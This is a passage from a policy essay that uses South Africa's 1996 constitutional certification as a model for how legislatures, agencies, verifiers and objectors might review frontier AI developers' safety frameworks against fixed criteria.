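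### Criteria as a bargain

The parties had good reason to write the principles carefully, because they would all live under the resulting constitution, whether in government or in opposition. They also settled the principles before anyone had written the final text, so no party could shape a principle to make a particular draft pass or fail.

The negotiators knew some things in advance. The ANC could expect to win the election, and the largest parties could expect to benefit from the power-sharing that Principle XXXII preserved. When Parliament added the comparative criterion, the interim Constitution that served as its baseline was already in print. So the principles reflect some self-interest, but the power-sharing rule would expire in 1999, which limited what the parties could gain from it.

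The principles also had a weak democratic basis. Iain Currie and Johann de Waal, in a handbook on the Bill of Rights quoted by The Heritage Portal (2025), point out that the Constitutional Assembly was the pinnacle of the new democratic institutions. Yet an unelected court judged its work by principles that unelected negotiators had formulated. The Court conceded that the negotiators had no mandate and that the interim Constitution had no claim to lasting legitimacy. It answered that the Assembly could depart from the interim Constitution however it liked, provided it kept to the principles. That answer does not justify the principles themselves. The best defence of them is the practical one that, without them, the government might not have agreed to an election at all.

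A legislature regulating AI companies does not need this defence, because it already has a mandate and does not need the companies' consent. But it will find it hard to reproduce South Africa's bargain, which produced demanding principles because the negotiators wanted opposite things. Frontier developers compete for customers, but most of them would find loose criteria cheaper, so negotiations among them would not create the same opposition of interests. The people a dangerous model might harm have an interest in strict criteria, but they will take part only if someone includes them.

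The order of events is also different, because companies wrote their frameworks before California's legislators set the criteria. Most of the ten topics in SB 53 match components already in those frameworks, so legislators could predict before they voted which companies would comply. Criteria that follow existing texts this closely may do little more than record what the industry already does.

### Who could write criteria for AI

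Legislatures have the best claim to decide how much risk of catastrophe the public should bear, since this is a question of values that technical expertise alone cannot settle. California's SB 53 is an example, though specialists shaped it before legislators passed it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues trace its approach to the earlier *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The usual objection to legislatures setting the criteria is that few legislators can tell whether a company has put its threshold for help with biological weapons in the right place. California dealt with this by naming the topics a framework must cover and leaving the content to developers. This avoids technical mistakes, but it also lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Legislators could instead write the limit on risk into the statute and let specialists work out how to measure it.

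An agency can employ those specialists and revise its rules without waiting for a new statute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after more than 240 organisations had commented on drafts. That framework covers AI in general, and New York's new office could write something more specific to frontier models. But an agency could come to serve the companies it regulates, a problem known as capture, because both recruit from a small pool of experts. The author notes in the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues show how small that pool is. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, and an agency that refused to hire such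 people would probably be incompetent. An agency can reduce the risk of capture by publishing its reasons for each criterion and making staff wait before they join a company they have regulated.

Standards bodies already write criteria that auditors use to certify companies. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Experts from national standards bodies drafted it, and those bodies voted on it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. The certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Large companies can also afford to send staff to years of meetings, which most citizens' groups cannot. National voting stops any one company from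 dictating the result, but it helps little when the large companies all want the same thing. Public money for independent participants would do more.

Developers wrote some of their own criteria in the Seoul commitments. This creates an obvious risk of capture, and the clause on outside scrutiny is weak, as one would expect. But developers know which tests are feasible, and a company that helped write a rule can hardly call it unreasonable.

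The EU's Code of Practice drew on the industry's knowledge without letting the industry write the text. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants contributed, including model developers, academics and civil society organisations. Developers could object to parts of the text but not veto it. Each could refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, but the AI Act's duties would still apply to it.

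Outside researchers have written the most detailed criteria. Stelling and colleagues scored company frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in older high-risk industries. Researchers have no public mandate and cannot see most of what happens inside a company, so they may ask for things no developer can deliver. But their criteria bind nobody until an accountable body adopts them, and before then companies can explain why a particular criterion would not work.

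South Africa's technical committee was in much the same position. Its members supplied the expertise and the Council supplied the authority, so neither needed both. For AI, researchers and agency staff could write the drafts, developers could comment on them, and a legislature or an agency answerable to it could decide. To replace the missing opponent, the body that discusses the drafts would need members whose interests conflict with the developers', such as insurers, security officials and groups representing the public. At Kempton Park every participant had the same number of delegates, regardless of the size of its following, and a similar rule would stop the biggest companies from taking most of the seats.

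### Criteria for risks that change within months

The interim Constitution gave the Assembly two years to pass a text, so the principles did not have to remain usable for long. They also dealt with parliaments, courts and taxes, which lawyers had studied for centuries. AI criteria can go out of date much faster. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face raised doubts about California's definition of a critical safety incident within about a year of its enactment. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that formerly hypothetical risks have since become documented concerns, with models finding and exploiting unknown software vulnerabilities. They also expect California will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research.

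This difference is serious, but it affects some criteria much more than others. A rule that every threshold must be measurable, or that a named person must be able to stop a release, would have made as much sense in 2023 as it does now. Computing thresholds, testing methods and lists of dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly. Legislators therefore need a way to update only some of the criteria, and the available methods treat developers and reviewers differently.

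**Fixed principles**, the method South Africa used, let a developer write its framework knowing that the wording of the criteria will not change. But principles that have to last must be broad, and broad wording makes it hard to predict how a reviewer will apply it. The reviewer's discretion also grows as the technology moves away from what the drafters had in mind. Judges applying "universally accepted" in Principle II could consult decades of human rights law, whereas a reviewer applying a phrase like "state-of-the-art safeguards" would have only a few years of practice to consult, mostly that of the companies under review.

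The interim Constitution partly addressed this kind of uncertainty. Under section 71(4), one-fifth of the Assembly's members could have a draft provision referred to the Constitutional Court for an opinion on whether it would comply. A reviewer of safety frameworks could offer the same service, so a developer would learn how the reviewer read a broad criterion before committing to a text.

**Dated editions** would work like technical standards. The responsible body would publish a 2028 edition, for example, and announce when it took effect. The reviewer would check each framework against the edition in force when the developer filed it. Because each edition only has to last until the next one, its criteria can be specific, which gives developers clear notice and leaves reviewers less to interpret. The drawback is that new criteria take time to reach developers. If the body revised its criteria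 once a year and gave developers six months to prepare, a risk that appeared just after one edition was finished would not be covered by binding criteria for 18 months. ISO normally reviews its standards only every five years, which would be far too slow for frontier models.

**Delegated updates** are faster. The legislature fixes the purpose and main duties and lets an agency change the details. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ computing threshold, though the European Parliament or the Council can object. California's law is more cautious. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. An agency with full delegated power could respond to a new risk within weeks, but developers would get less notice. If the same agency also reviewed frameworks, it could respond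 to one it disliked by adding a criterion that the framework would fail. South Africa's Constitutional Court could not have done this because it had no power to change the principles.

A comparative criterion needs less updating, because its standard rises whenever a company improves its framework. But it rewards a company for starting with a weak framework, and it could oblige a developer to keep a safeguard that no longer works. Using the word "substantially", as Principle XVIII.2 does, would allow some flexibility but give the reviewer more discretion. Such a criterion would help catch companies that weaken their frameworks without announcing it, but it could not replace a minimum standard.

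The most workable arrangement is probably for a statute to set the lasting requirements, including the maximum acceptable risk, and for an agency separate from the reviewer to publish a yearly edition of those that may need to change. If a danger could not wait for the next edition, the agency could issue an emergency criterion with written reasons. That criterion would apply to every framework immediately and lapse after a few months unless the next edition included it. Ordinary changes would apply only to frameworks filed after the changes took effect, so a developer who wrote a framework to meet one edition would not be judged by another.

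## Who reviews the text, and who may object

The parties that negotiated the principles did not trust one another to apply them. The National Party would not have accepted the new majority as the judge of the majority's own draft, and the ANC had little reason to rely on apartheid-era judges. The negotiators therefore gave the decision to a Constitutional Court that had not yet been created.

### The Constitutional Court as arbiter

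The interim Constitution created a Constitutional Court of eleven members, some of them serving Supreme Court judges and others experts in constitutional law. All eleven had to sit together, so nobody could pick a favourable panel. A new Judicial Service Commission helped screen the appointment and removal of judges. Its 17 members came from all three branches of government, the legal profession and the universities. In its first judgment, the Court described these arrangements as an attempt to ensure an impartial certification decision.

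One judge fell ill during the hearing, and the other ten issued a single unanimous judgment. Their unanimity made it harder for the losing side to dismiss the result as the work of one faction.

The judges still had ties to the process. Arthur Chaskalson, who had worked on the principles, had also helped to found the Legal Resources Centre, a public-interest law firm that lodged submissions in the case. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small profession, but having helped to write the criteria is a less serious conflict than having helped to write the text under review. A scientist who drafted a criterion for AI frameworks may read into it intentions that the words do not express, but could reasonably sit as a reviewer because they have no stake in whether a particular framework passes. A consultant who advised a company on its framework should not review it, because they would be judging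 their own work.

### The democratic objection

The criticism of the unelected negotiators also applies to the judges, who stopped a text that an elected Assembly had adopted by a large majority. Currie and de Waal, quoted by The Heritage Portal, call the review "unprecedented and extraordinary".

One defence of the Court's review is that the Assembly got its power to write a constitution from the same document that required certification. South Africans elected the Assembly's members in April 1994 under rules that had already been published, so the Court was enforcing the terms of the Assembly's mandate. This shows that the review was lawful, but it is weaker support for the claim that the review was democratic, because voters could not elect an Assembly free of those limits.

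The Court's narrow role is a better answer. The judges could refuse a text but not write one, and they said they had no power to judge the Assembly's political choices. Somebody also had to decide whether a text complied, and the Assembly's majority could not credibly judge its own work.

A frontier developer cannot object that its reviewer is unelected, because nobody elected the developer either. A reviewer acting under a statute has a better claim to speak for the public than the company does. South Africans worried that judges might block an elected body's work too readily, but a reviewer of safety frameworks is more likely to approve too much, because it would be under pressure from some of the world's richest companies.

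### The hearing, step by step

On 10 May 1996, two days after the vote, the Assembly's chairperson sent the text to the Court and certified that it complied with the principles. In directions dated 13 May, the Constitutional Court of South Africa (1996) still told the Assembly to lodge a written argument by 4 June showing that the text complied with each principle. The Assembly therefore had to defend the text even on principles that nobody had accused it of breaching.

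Political parties in the Assembly had until 20 May to say they wished to speak and until 4 June to lodge their arguments. The Assembly then had two weeks to reply. Some parties had voted for the text while announcing that they would oppose its certification, so they could accept a political compromise without giving up their legal objections. Inkatha, which had stayed out of the drafting, objected in Court alongside the province of KwaZulu-Natal.

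Nobody else had a legal right to take part, but the Court invited anyone to object in up to 1,000 words. Objectors had to identify the provision or omission they objected to, the principle they said it breached, and their grounds. The deadline was 27 May in the directions and 31 May in the public notice, but the Court also accepted late submissions. Objectors could write in any official language. They had to supply 25 copies, or one if they were poor, and send another to the Assembly so that the drafters would know which objections to answer.

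Five political parties and 84 private parties objected. Their objections and supporting arguments ran to some 2,500 pages, and the Court found that many of them misunderstood its task. People asked for a right to own firearms, for English as the only official language and for the words "In humble submission to Almighty God" in the preamble, and one objector wanted news to be more accessible. The rule that objectors must name a principle made such complaints easy to recognise, though it did not keep them out. The Court asked for fuller argument only when an objection raised a new and relevant issue.

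The judges chose 27 of the private participants to speak, based on how new, important and strong their points were. Oral argument took nine days between 1 and 11 July. On each topic, the Assembly's lawyers spoke first, the objectors followed and the Assembly replied. Supporters of the text could also make submissions. For example, Business South Africa objected to the text's treatment of lockouts, while the Congress of South African Trade Unions defended it. On the last day, the Court heard argument on questions the judges themselves had raised.

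Because section 71(2) covered all the provisions, the Court had to check even those nobody had challenged. Otherwise, the parties could have agreed to keep quiet about a defect that suited them all. The objections still helped the judges find problems. The Human Rights Committee of South Africa, for instance, objected to the section on constitutional amendment, which the Court later found inadequate.

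Three private objectors complained about the procedure, including how little time the public had. Two weeks is short for reading a whole constitution, but the Assembly had published drafts as it worked, so people who followed the process had already seen most of the text. A developer that showed outsiders only its finished framework would need to give them more time.

### What a developer would have to argue

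In AI, the closest equivalent to the Assembly's compliance argument is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators already have to write them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers could submit one before a large training run, covering the model's expected capabilities and risks, information security and plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on it, and regulators might eventually have to approve the run. A compliance argument could be much shorter than a safety case because it would defend the wording of a framework rather than a particular activity.

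For each criterion, the developer would quote the passage it relied on and explain why that passage was sufficient. For a criterion on measurable decision rules, for example, it might cite its rule on biological weapons, including the test score that triggers the rule and the share of requests its filters must stop, and defend both figures. Under a comparative criterion, it would also list every change since the last version and defend any that weakened the framework.

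This exercise would expose vague promises before the review began. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, quote a line from Anthropic's policy saying that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. A company could not cite that sentence to show that it will consult outsiders. It would have to rewrite the sentence, for example by stating what would trigger a consultation, as Homewood and colleagues recommend.

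Company lawyers would resist candour, however. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and an honest compliance argument would carry the same risk. A legislature could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using against a developer any admissions it makes in its compliance argument, while leaving them free to prove the same facts by other means. This protection should not cover false statements.

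### Who would object

An outsider who finds a defect in a framework currently has little power to make anyone consider it. In Illinois, for example, only the Attorney General can enforce the new law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). A right to object before a framework took effect would give outsiders a power they lack under the state laws.

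Rival developers would understand the framework best, since they run similar tests on similar models, but they would also gain from delaying a competitor. If every objection had to name a criterion, the reviewer could more easily dismiss complaints made only to cause delay. Rivals might also say nothing, because any strict reading of a criterion they won against a competitor would apply to them next, and this problem is harder to solve. South Africa's opposition parties had no such reason to keep quiet, so a reviewer of frameworks would have to do more of the searching for faults itself than the Constitutional Court did.

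A developer's staff know whether the procedures in its framework exist. But Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why employees withhold information from outside reviewers, including fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and a financial interest in a launch. The Court required objectors to give a name and address, which would deter most of these employees. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process for employees, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. That process is internal to the company, so certification would need a similar channel to the reviewer, who could investigate a tip and then question the developer without mentioning it.

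Outside researchers could easily use the South African form, because Stelling and colleagues' scores already contain much of what an objection would need. The wider public has the most at stake but would probably send many complaints about AI in general, as many South Africans sent complaints about abortion and guns. Such complaints would fail unless they named a criterion, but a citizens' group could still object that a framework omits a harm the criteria cover.

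The 1,000-word limit would save a reviewer less time now than it did in 1996, because anyone can have an AI model write a thousand correctly formatted objections in an afternoon. The reviewer would do better to follow the Court's practice and seek further argument only on new points. Software could group the duplicates, as long as a person reads each distinct objection.

### Objecting to a confidential draft

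Objectors can name a defective provision only if they can read it. Fortunately, most of a framework is not secret, since the state laws require large developers to publish theirs. A developer could publish its draft on the day it files it for review and black out only details that would help an attacker, such as the layout of its security systems. The reviewer would read the full version. (Whether the reviewer should also see the company's internal records is a separate question.)

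California's SB 813, the new law on private verifiers, has a useful rule on redactions. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier that removes information from a document it files must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. If developers had to do the same, an objector could argue that a redaction was too broad, or that nothing in the visible text met a particular criterion, much as South Africans could object to an omission. In the second case, the reviewer would have to confirm that the hidden passage met the criterion.

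Some disputes would depend on what the hidden passage says. In national security cases, some courts appoint a security-cleared lawyer to argue for a person who is not allowed to see the evidence, and a reviewer could appoint a technical specialist to do the same for objectors. The objectors would trust the result less because they would not learn what the specialist said, so as little of the text as possible should be hidden.

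Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 that came through third parties. They suggest supervised reading rooms and a log of every file a reviewer opens. These measures suit a handful of reviewers and specialists, but they could not protect a document sent to every objector.

### A court as reviewer

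The US Constitution almost certainly bars federal courts from certifying frameworks, though this would be the closest copy of South Africa's arrangement. Article III limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", so they may not give advisory opinions. In 1793 the Supreme Court's justices declined to answer President Washington's legal questions about the war between France and its enemies. In *Muskrat v. United States* (1911), the Court refused to decide a suit that Congress had authorised only to test whether certain laws were valid. A developer seeking approval for a framework would have suffered no injury, and might have no opponent.

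*Federal Radio Commission v. General Electric* (1930) suggests that federal courts could not certify safety frameworks, even though a certificate has legal consequences, which mere advice does not, and the courts have long granted some unopposed requests, such as petitions for naturalisation. Congress had let a court in Washington, D.C. revise decisions on radio licences, and the Supreme Court held that this work was administrative and that the Supreme Court therefore had no power to review it. Approving safety frameworks looks much more like licensing radio stations than like settling a dispute. If an agency refused a framework, however, a federal court could hear the developer's challenge, because the two sides would then have a concrete dispute.

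Article III does not bind state courts. The highest court of Massachusetts, for example, gives advisory opinions to the governor and legislature, but not to private companies.

Even where the law allowed it, a general court would be a poor choice because its judges would not be experts in safety frameworks the way South Africa's judges were in constitutions. The court would depend on expert witnesses, and the developer could afford the best ones. Federal judges would at least be independent, since they hold office for life on a public salary and seldom leave to work for AI developers.

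### Public agencies

An agency can hire the engineers and biologists that a court lacks, but it will struggle to keep them because frontier developers pay far more than governments. Staff who hope to join a developer later may hesitate to refuse its framework, and former employees of a developer may not think to question its assumptions. A waiting period between jobs at a developer and at the agency can reduce these risks, but a long one would discourage some good candidates from joining the agency.

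The agency's own funding is easier to protect. According to Cooley, New York and Illinois charge large developers an assessment to pay for administering their laws. A developer that dislikes the agency's decision must still pay a charge fixed by law, whereas it could refuse to give a private auditor next year's contract.

The federal proposals are weakest on political independence. The three main bills in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the President can dismiss at any time. A reviewer there might find it hard to refuse a company the President favoured or approve one the President disliked. The President has less influence over state agencies, but California's budget depends partly on taxes from the industry.

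A board whose members served fixed terms and were screened by a mixed commission would follow the South African design more closely. California nearly created one. An earlier version of SB 813 included an AI Standards and Safety Commission, but legislators removed the commission in August 2026, and the software trade association BSA welcomed the change.

The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position than any American agency, because it already receives full frameworks. It is also well protected from the companies. The EU's budget pays for it, and most of the developers it supervises are American, so it has little reason to protect them as local employers. EU staff rules require officials to report jobs they take within two years of leaving, and let the institution forbid those that conflict with its interests. The Office is less protected from politics, because it is a department of the European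 Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade policy and could be tempted to soften a decision during a trade dispute with the United States.

### Private verifiers

California has decided to rely at least partly on private reviewers. Under SB 813, its Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the companion law, AB 1405, sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that only registered auditors may conduct the audits AB 1405 covers from 2029, and that OpenAI supported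 both laws.

SB 813 does not require OpenAI or any other developer to hire a verifier. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the first version would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. This gives companies less reason to seek an audit, but it also reduces the harm a careless audit can do.

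SB 813 would also need common criteria before its verifiers could certify a framework in the South African sense. Each organization applying to be a verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same framework without either making a mistake.

Homewood and colleagues compare the skills of six kinds of firm. They rate the Big Four accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews and handling sensitive information, but low on knowledge of frontier AI. They rate specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research the opposite way, so they suggest combining the two. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they concern reviews of whether a company follows its framework. The combination also makes sense for reviewing the framework's text, which requires careful reading and an understanding of what the tests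 can measure.

Pay is the hardest problem. SB 813 lets a verifier accept market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for approval, but the verifier still wants to be hired again. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets may be lenient to keep large clients, and that small firms may feel this pressure more. There are only a few frontier developers, so a specialist firm that lost one as a client could lose much of its income.

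Evaluators also depend on companies for access. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes Bauer-Kahan on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, but such caution is to be expected when a company can decide whether its critics return. Even a nonprofit may need the company's help. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI itself, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The credits are not evidence that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an investigator without them would have needed another way to pay for the work.

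Employees of a verifier can also leave to work for a developer, and SB 813 sets no waiting period. It only requires the agency to consider how well each verifier manages its conflicts of interest.

### Separating the decision from the technical work

Most of these conflicts arise because the developer chooses the verifier, pays it and controls its access. A public body could instead assign a verifier to each framework, pay it from a charge on all large developers, and require the developer to cooperate. A verifier would then lose nothing by being strict. California's AB 1, with its state-assigned evaluators, would move in this direction.

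The verifier should advise rather than decide. A board whose members serve fixed terms could rule on each framework after reading the verifier's analysis, the developer's compliance argument and any objections, and the courts could hear appeals. The board would be harder to capture than a private firm and better informed than a judge. It would cost more than using either, but only a few companies would need its approval.

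The public should also be able to complain about the reviewers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 version of AB 1405 included a website where people could report misconduct by auditors. A developer's staff might use such a site most, since they would see how the reviewers behaved inside the company.

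## The test: whether the text complies, not whether it is wise

The Constitutional Court had to decide whether the Assembly's text complied with the Constitutional Principles. It could not approve or refuse a provision based on whether the provision was wise. The judges explained their method before they turned to the objections, so readers could check whether they kept to it.

### Compliance and merit

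In its first judgment, the Court described certification as a legal exercise. Where the principles allowed several solutions, the choice belonged to the Assembly. The Court gave no view on whether the country should restore the death penalty, permit abortion or ban pornography, because no principle settled these questions. Some objectors also complained that the Assembly had ignored their submissions or lacked transparency, but the Court held that this would be irrelevant even if true.

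This approach left the drafters a lot of room. One objector argued that ministers should have to give up their seats in Parliament, because Principle VI requires a separation of powers. The judges observed that ministers must leave the legislature in the United States, France and the Netherlands but may keep their seats in Germany. The principle did not prescribe a particular form of separation, so the text complied regardless of which country's system works best.

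The judges sometimes criticized the text even where it complied. It contained a table of rights that the government could not suspend in an emergency, but the table did not fully protect an accused person's right to have a court exclude evidence obtained by violating the Bill of Rights. The judges could think of no good reason for this and told the Assembly to draw such distinctions "more rationally and thoughtfully". They did not count the table as a failure, because another clause allowed only those suspensions that an emergency strictly required, and suspending this right could never meet that condition. Three days after the judgment, the Assembly's counsel, Wim Trengove, advised it to correct the table even though compliance did not require the change (Constitutional Assembly, *Certification Judgement Opinion*, 1996).

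A compliance test would stop a reviewer from rejecting a safety framework merely because the reviewer would have chosen different safeguards. One developer might filter dangerous requests, while another might sell its most capable model only to customers it had vetted. If the criterion is a limit on the remaining risk, both could pass, and developers would remain free to seek better methods. But a compliance test is only as demanding as its criteria. Since California's ten topics require only descriptions, a reviewer applying them would have to pass even a framework it considered reckless. The reviewer could publish its misgivings, as the Court did about the emergency table, but the company could ignore them.

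Compliance is also harder to separate from merit when a criterion contains a word like "appropriate". Principle XXV required "appropriate" fiscal powers for local government, and the text let municipalities impose excise taxes. The judges decided some of these taxes were inappropriate for municipalities, which is close to deciding they were a bad idea.

The judges had more guidance when a principle referred to outside practice. Principle II protected "universally accepted" rights, so when objectors complained about the property clause, the judges surveyed treaties and foreign constitutions. They found no universally accepted wording and dismissed the complaint. AI has no comparable body of practice yet, so legislators who want a compliance test should use measurable terms where they can. Where they have to write "adequate", they should admit that they are asking the reviewer to judge merit.

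### Reading the principles

The judges read the principles in light of their purpose, which was to create a democratic state whose citizens could exercise their fundamental rights, and refused to apply the wording with "technical rigidity". A reviewer who read AI criteria this way could reject a framework that met a criterion in form only. For example, if a criterion requires a named officer with the power to stop a release, a company might name an executive whose bonus depends on the release going ahead. That appointment would match the wording but probably defeat the purpose. However, a reviewer could also invent a purpose and use it to add requirements. The South African judges could find the principles' purpose in the preamble to the interim Constitution, and legislators could guard against invention by publishing a short statement of purpose with each AI criterion.

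The Court also read all the principles together, so that none conflicted with another. Principle XIX required the provinces to have some exclusive powers, but Principle XXI.2 required the national government to be able to intervene for reasons such as national security. The judges concluded that a power could be "exclusive" even if Parliament could override it on those limited grounds. Criteria for AI will conflict similarly. One might require companies to publish their test results while another requires them to protect information that would help an attacker. A reviewer who read the two together could accept a framework in which the company promised to publish how often its safeguards failed but to withhold the prompts that defeated them.

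The judges also assessed each provision of the text alone and in combination with the others. A reviewer of frameworks would have to do the same, because a firm promise to pause development means little if a later provision lets the chief executive waive any promise.

Next, the Court checked the text's basic structure. The judges used the principles to identify 14 features that any compliant constitution needed, including constitutional supremacy, regular elections and an independent judiciary. If the text had lacked them, the Court would have refused certification without examining the details. The text had them, so all the failures the Court later found were in the details.

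In a structural check of a safety framework, the reviewer could look for thresholds, tests, safeguards, decision rules and governance provisions. This might take a few days and would spare the reviewer a long study of a document that was bound to fail. But a developer refused at this stage would not learn about its smaller mistakes until it had repaired the structure and filed again. The reviewer could reduce this problem by listing any it had already noticed.

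To pass the detailed check, the text had to be consistent with every principle and give effect to each one. A text that contradicted no principle could therefore fail because of what it left out. For example, a framework that never mentions the company's internal use of its models does not contradict a criterion requiring safeguards for that use, but it does not give effect to the criterion either.

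### Three provisions that failed

Principle XXVIII required the constitution to protect the right of "employers and employees" to engage in collective bargaining. Section 23, on labour relations, gave this right to trade unions and employers' organisations. Business South Africa objected that the section left out individual employers.

The judges reasoned that a single worker cannot bargain collectively, so protecting trade unions was enough for employees. But a single employer can bargain with its whole workforce, and many do. The objection succeeded because the principle protected employers, while the text protected only their organisations. Trengove's remedy was to give individual employers the right to bargain collectively too.

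Business South Africa also argued that the text should protect an employer's right to lock workers out, since it protected the right to strike. The Court rejected this argument because the principle protected bargaining without specifying any tactic that either side could use, and only a handful of national constitutions recognised a right to lock out. The two results show that the Court was not simply favouring employers or unions. A safety framework could easily have the same defect as section 23. If a criterion required protection for employees and contractors who report dangers, a framework that protected only employees would fail, however generous it was to them.

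Principle XV required "special procedures involving special majorities" for constitutional amendments. For most amendments, section 74 required the votes of two-thirds of all members of the National Assembly, the lower house, which meant 267 of 400. An ordinary bill could pass with 101 votes if only 201 members attended and all of them voted.

The two-thirds rule was clearly a special majority, but the judges also looked for a special procedure and found none. The other house of Parliament had no part in most amendments. Amendments required no special notice or extra time for reflection, and a bill about something else could include one. The two-thirds rule did require more members to attend, but the judges treated this as part of the special majority, so Section 74 failed.

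The Assembly could reasonably have read Principle XV differently, because a vote that needs a two-thirds majority is arguably itself a special procedure "involving" a special majority. But the judges thought the principle was meant to protect the constitution from the political agendas of ordinary majorities, and their stricter reading served that purpose better. They left the Assembly to choose the procedure, which could be, for example, a notice period or a vote in the other house. Likewise, a criterion might require a company to get board approval and observe a waiting period before it weakens a safeguard. A framework that required only board approval would fail, but the reviewer could let the company decide the length of the wait.

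Section 196 created the Public Service Commission, a body meant to keep government employment fair. Principle XXIX required the constitution to provide for and safeguard the Commission's independence and impartiality. The section described the Commission as independent, required it to be impartial, and gave it the task of promoting the values and principles of public administration, but listed no powers.

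The judges looked at what public service commissions do in other countries. England's supervised recruitment to the civil service, India's government had to consult its commission on appointments and discipline, and Namibia's commission gave advice that the government could ignore. The Court could therefore infer very little from the name alone. The judges reasoned that Principle XXIX was meant to make the Commission a check on ministers, and they could not tell whether this one would be without knowing its powers and protections. Without those details, they also could not decide whether the provinces would control their own staff.

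Trengove understood the Constitutional Court of South Africa to have left open whether the Commission was independent enough. But the Court listed section 196, which covers the Commission, among the provisions that did not comply. The Court had to certify every provision, so a doubt it could not resolve counted against the text.

Section 196 is probably the most useful of the three provisions for AI. A framework might create a safety council, call it independent and ask it to promote responsible development. If the framework doesn't say whether the council can see test results or delay a launch, a reviewer cannot tell whether the council can check management or only hold discussions.

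### When a text may leave details out

The judges said the Assembly could leave details to later legislation as long as the constitution itself expressed what the principles required. The text left details to legislation in many places, and the Court usually accepted this.

For example, Principle VII required independent courts, but the text did not say how magistrates would be appointed or dismissed. It left this to an Act of Parliament, which had to ensure that both happened "without favour or prejudice". Objectors wanted more, but the judges were satisfied because a court could strike down an Act that undermined magistrates' independence. They also let Parliament decide how to appoint and remove the governor of the Reserve Bank, the central bank. The text made protecting the currency the bank's main purpose and required the bank to work independently.

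Section 196 also promised independence and left the rest to legislation, but it failed because it didn't describe the Public Service Commission's work. Everybody knew what a magistrate or a central bank does, so a court could tell whether a later law interfered with that work. Parliament could have given the Commission only trivial duties, and a court would have had nothing to compare them with. A text can therefore leave out details if it sets a standard for testing whatever is added later. Without that standard, reviewers can't assess either the text or the later additions.

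The text's treatment of freedom of information shows how to leave a gap safely. Principle IX required the constitution to provide for this freedom. The text gave everyone a broad right to information held by the state but suspended it until Parliament passed a detailed law, which it had three years to do. Until then, people could demand only the information they needed to exercise or protect their rights. The judges found this temporary right too narrow to satisfy the principle, but they accepted the arrangement because they read it to mean that the full right would take effect automatically if Parliament missed the deadline.

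Gaps in a safety framework are more dangerous than gaps in a constitution because the company, not a legislature, fills them, through internal procedures, test plans and decisions that executives make shortly before a launch. Courts could review the laws that filled the constitution's gaps, but outsiders may never see a company's internal procedures. The state laws that require developers to follow their frameworks help little here, because neither an attorney general nor an Illinois auditor can fault a company for breaking a commitment that its framework doesn't contain. Europe's AI Office can at least see how signatories of the Code of Practice filled some of the gaps, from the model reports they submit.

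A reviewer therefore has reason to allow fewer omissions in a framework than the Court allowed in the constitution. It can't forbid them all, because nobody knows how to test for some capabilities that models don't yet have. But it could require the framework to state the standard each missing procedure must meet, and require the company to submit the procedure once it is written. The framework could also copy the device that saved the freedom of information clause: if the company had no reliable test for a particular danger by a fixed date, its strictest safeguards would apply automatically until it developed one. This would give the company a reason to develop the test promptly, whereas under an open-ended promise it benefits from waiting.

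### Reading ambiguity in the drafter's favour

Some provisions were unclear rather than incomplete. If a provision could reasonably be read in two ways and only one complied with the principles, the Court adopted that reading.

The rule had limits. When objectors attacked the municipal excise taxes, the Assembly's lawyers argued that the term meant charges on services such as water and electricity. But their own supporting material showed that it ordinarily meant taxes on goods such as alcohol, tobacco and fuel. The judges found the term ambiguous but refused to adopt the lawyers' reading, predicting "a tyranny of uncertainty and litigation". The rule also applied only to the Assembly's text. When a principle's meaning was in doubt, as with the "special procedures" in Principle XV, the judges followed its purpose even if that made the text fail.

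Reading a text favourably makes sense when an elected assembly has written it, because unelected judges should hesitate to reject a provision that has an acceptable meaning. The Assembly also could not easily say which meaning it had intended, since its 490 members may have voted for the same words for different reasons. Finally, judges would settle future disputes about the meaning, and the Court expected them to follow its reading.

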